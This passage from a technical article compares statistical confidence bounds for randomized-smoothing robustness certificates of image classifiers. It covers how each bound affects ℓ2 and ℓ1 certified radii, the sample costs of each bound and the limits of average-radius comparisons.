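| Wilson (not valid for every p_A) | 3.73 | 2.29 | 0.241 | 2.35 |
| Betting sequence | 3.65 | 2.27 | 0.233 | 2.29 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 3.57 | 2.28 | 0.237 | 2.10 |
| Union-bound sequence | 3.55 | 2.26 | 0.231 | 2.01 |
| Hoeffding | 2.52 | 2.15 | 0.238 | 1.57 |
| Wald (invalid) | infinite | 2.29 | 0.241 | infinite |

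When 1% of the noisy samples vote against the top class, every valid bound except Hoeffding's gives a radius within 0.03σ of Clopper–Pearson's. Even if p_A were known to be exactly 0.99, the radius would be 2.33σ, only 0.04σ more than Clopper–Pearson gives. Random sampling changes the radius by about 0.012σ from one run to the next, which is about as much as the 0.013σ lost by switching from Clopper–Pearson to empirical Bernstein.

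At a 60 to 40 split, Hoeffding's bound gives a larger radius than empirical Bernstein, because the variance is close to its maximum and estimating it gains nothing. The two sequences give the smallest radii. The betting sequence loses about 3% of the radius at this split and 4% with unanimous votes, so checking during sampling reduces the radius by a similar proportion in both cases. Hoeffding's loss falls from 34% with unanimous votes to 1% at this split.

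### The same gaps in samples

A certifier can make up for a looser bound by drawing more samples. The next table shows how many times more samples each bound needs to match Clopper–Pearson's result from 100,000, if the share of dissenting votes stays the same.

| Bound | All votes agree | 1% dissent | 40% dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 1.4 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Chernoff | 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Betting sequence | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
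| Union-bound sequence | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 2.6 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Hoeffding | 7,240 | 34 | 1.5 |

These multiples reveal costs that the radii conceal. With 1% dissent, the betting sequence loses only 0.02σ, but recovering it takes 2.8 times as many runs of the network. The same loss could justify a confidence sequence or rule it out, depending on whether the user cares about the last 1% of the radius. (The union-bound sequence has the same multiple in every column because it next catches up at its check after 262,144 votes.)

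Collecting the 724 million unanimous votes that Hoeffding's bound requires is impractical. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds for 100,000 votes on one ImageNet image, and at that rate 724 million would take more than nine days.

### How much α matters

Lowering α from 0.001 to 10⁻⁶ reduces the Clopper–Pearson radius from 3.81σ to 3.64σ when all 100,000 votes agree, from 2.29σ to 2.27σ when 99,000 agree, and from 0.241σ to 0.234σ when 60,000 agree. Switching to the betting sequence at the original α reduces the radius by a similar amount in each case.

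A looser bound reduces the certified radius as much as a stricter α would under Clopper–Pearson. After 100,000 unanimous votes, Clopper–Pearson at α = 0.00007 gives the same radius as the Wilson bound at α = 0.001. To match the other bounds at α = 0.001, Clopper–Pearson would need an α of about 0.000002 for the betting bound, about 0.00000002 for empirical Bernstein and about 10⁻²⁵⁶ for Hoeffding. A user who chooses one of these looser bounds gets the smaller radius but can still claim only a failure probability of at most 0.001.

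This agrees with the weak effect of α that Cohen and colleagues found on ImageNet at σ = 0.25. At that noise level, lowering α from 0.001 to 10⁻⁶ reduces the largest certifiable radius from 0.95 to 0.91. For an image where 1% of the noisy samples are assigned a different class, the radius stays at 0.57.

They also projected the curve for larger and smaller samples. The number of samples affects the largest radii much more than α does, as the Clopper–Pearson radii in the next table show.

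| n | All votes agree | 1% dissent | 40% dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 1.35σ | none |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 1.98σ | 0.13σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 2.21σ | 0.21σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 2.29σ | 0.24σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ | 2.31σ | 0.25σ |

The projections assume that vote shares would stay the same at other sample sizes. This is reasonable for smaller samples but optimistic for larger ones when an image's votes were unanimous. A network that made no errors in 100,000 runs may well make a few in a million, and the radius would then not reach 4.35σ.

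*Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* reports that drawing ten or a hundred times fewer samples commonly reduces the radius by about 20%. Starting from 100,000 votes, the table gives losses of 3% and 14% at 1% dissent, but 16% and 35% when all votes agree, so the average depends on the mix of inputs. For a single input, the paper predicts a typical radius of about

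σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A − z·√(p_A(1 − p_A)/n)).

This approximation works for moderate p_A but is inaccurate near 1. For a network that errs on one noise draw in 100,000, the approximation predicts a radius of 3.94σ at n = 100,000, which is larger than Clopper–Pearson can certify at that n, whatever the count.

### The largest certifiable radius

The largest radius that Clopper–Pearson can give is

R_max = σ·Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

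The largest certifiable radius grows without limit as the number of samples n increases, but very slowly, roughly as √(2·ln n). Cohen and colleagues say a radius of 4σ takes about 100,000 samples, but their formula requires about 218,000, all unanimous. A radius of 5σ would take 24 million.

Certified-accuracy curves drop suddenly at this ceiling because all images with unanimous counts have this same radius. So the height of the curve just before the drop is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly on every noisy copy.

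Changing the bound moves the drop in the curve and can also change the drop's shape. Under Clopper–Pearson, images with 0 to 100 dissenting votes in 100,000 have radii from 3.81σ down to 3.00σ. Under Hoeffding's bound, the same images have radii from 2.52σ down to 2.46σ, so the curve falls steeply even before its end.

The ceiling is also a quick check on published results. Cohen and colleagues list 19% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 2.0 with σ = 0.50 in one table. At their default settings, the ceiling for σ = 0.50 is 1.91, so the listed σ is probably a misprint.

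Delattre and colleagues report that their soft-score method certifies 14.31% of ImageNet images at radius 3, with 10,000 samples, α = 0.001 and noise levels of at most 1. But at these settings their empirical Bernstein bound allows a radius of at most 2.92, even if every score is 1, so the 14.31% must have come from different settings or a different bound. The baseline's 14.01% is possible because the Clopper–Pearson bound allows a radius of up to 3.20.

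A ceiling would also explain why, in Liang's CIFAR-10 comparison, the separate Clopper–Pearson bounds certify nothing from 3.0 onwards. The horizontal axis appears to show the margin Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B), not the radius, and the sample size appears to be 100. At α = 0.001, two bounds, each at α/2, give a margin of at most 2.90, which fits the drop. Without dividing α, the limit would still be about 3.00. If these are the settings, Liang's own method can't validly certify the 53.8% reported at margins from 3.5 to 4.5.

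### Which inputs are affected

For a preset radius, the choice of bound affects only inputs whose vote counts fall between the bounds' thresholds. With 100,000 votes, Clopper–Pearson certifies a radius of 2σ if at most about 2,130 votes are for other classes. Empirical Bernstein allows 2,081 such votes and Hoeffding allows 1,687. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of their ImageNet images at a radius of 2σ (0.5 with σ = 0.25). With Hoeffding's bound, they would have lost only the images with between 1,688 and about 2,130 votes for other classes.

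Clopper–Pearson certifies a radius of 3σ with up to 100 dissenting votes, Wilson with up to 99, Chernoff with 94, empirical Bernstein with 81 and betting with about 80. Hoeffding's bound can't certify 3σ at all. Cohen and colleagues certified 12% of the ImageNet images at a radius of 3.0 with σ = 1, and would have certified none with Hoeffding. Most of those images would probably still have been certified with empirical Bernstein, which would have excluded only those with 82 to 100 dissenting votes.

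The choice of bound can also affect whether an input near p_A = 1/2 gets any certificate. The lower bound on p_A exceeds 1/2 at about 50,490 votes out of 100,000 with Clopper–Pearson and about 50,800 with the betting sequence. Few inputs fall between these counts, and their radii are close to zero.

Many inputs get no certified radius from any of these bounds because the probability of the correct class is below 1/2. Sun and colleagues found that this was true of 20% to 50% of CIFAR-10 inputs, depending on the training method and the noise. The more recent training methods they examined also leave more inputs with probabilities close to 0 or 1 than simple training with Gaussian noise does. The choice of bound therefore matters more for newer networks, because more of their inputs have probabilities near 1, where the radius is most sensitive to the bound.

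It matters most of all to the average certified radius, a common measure for comparing networks, which counts misclassified inputs as 0. Sun and colleagues illustrate its dependence on sample size with two classifiers on a dataset with two equally common classes. The first always returns the same class, so it is right about half the inputs with unanimous votes. The second gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on every input. With σ = 1 and α = 0.001, the averages are:

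| Votes per input | Always the same class | Correct with probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking changes twice, and above 200 votes the useless classifier always has the larger average radius. Changing the bound can have as large an effect as changing the sample size. At 100,000 votes, Clopper–Pearson gives average radii of 1.91 for the useless classifier and 1.26 for the other, while Hoeffding gives 1.26 and 1.25. Comparing average radii is therefore meaningful only if both networks were certified with the same bound, n and α. Even then, the average increases mainly through progress on inputs that were already easy. Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the distribution of p_A instead.

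### Why the bound matters less for ℓ1 certificates

All the radii so far measure Euclidean (ℓ2) distance. An ℓ1 certificate instead limits the sum of the absolute changes to all the pixels. To obtain one, a certifier can add noise drawn uniformly between −b and b to each pixel.

The noisy copies of an input then fill a box with sides of length 2b. If an attacker changes the pixels by amounts δ₁, δ₂ and so on, the box moves, and the part of it that no longer overlaps the old box is at most

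(|δ₁| + |δ₂| + …)/(2b)

of its volume. In the worst case, all of the lost part belonged to the top class. That class then keeps a probability of at least p_A minus this share, which stays above 1/2 as long as the sum of the changes is less than

R = b·(2p_A − 1).

This radius increases linearly with p_A at a slope of 2b and reaches its maximum of b at p_A = 1. The next table gives the radii in units of b for 100,000 votes at α = 0.001.

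| Bound | All votes agree | 99,000 agree | 60,000 agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.9999 | 0.9780 | 0.1904 |
| Betting sequence | 0.9997 | 0.9766 | 0.1842 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.9996 | 0.9772 | 0.1876 |
| Hoeffding | 0.9882 | 0.9682 | 0.1882 |

In the ℓ1 case, Hoeffding's bound reduces the radius for a unanimous count by 1.2%, compared with 34% in the Gaussian case. Lowering α to 10⁻⁶ reduces it by about 0.01%, which agrees with Voráček's remark that α is "absolutely negligible" here. When a draw puts the randomized bound at 1, the radius is b instead of infinite. Near p_A = 1/2, the Gaussian radius is also almost linear, so the relative losses at 60,000 votes are nearly the same for both norms.

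Clopper–Pearson comes within 0.014% of the maximum for unanimous votes, so a large improvement on those inputs has to come from the radius formula. Voráček and Hein (2023), in *Improving l1-Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing by Leveraging Box Constraints*, use the fact that every pixel of a valid image lies between 0 and 1 to derive larger ℓ1 certificates without changing the classifier or the noise.

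ℓ1 certificates can be computed without a confidence bound. Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness*, replace the independent noise with a scheme that needs randomness in only one dimension. Because pixels in digital images take a limited number of values, there are few enough noise values to compute p_A exactly. The certificate then has no failure probability and is much faster to compute.
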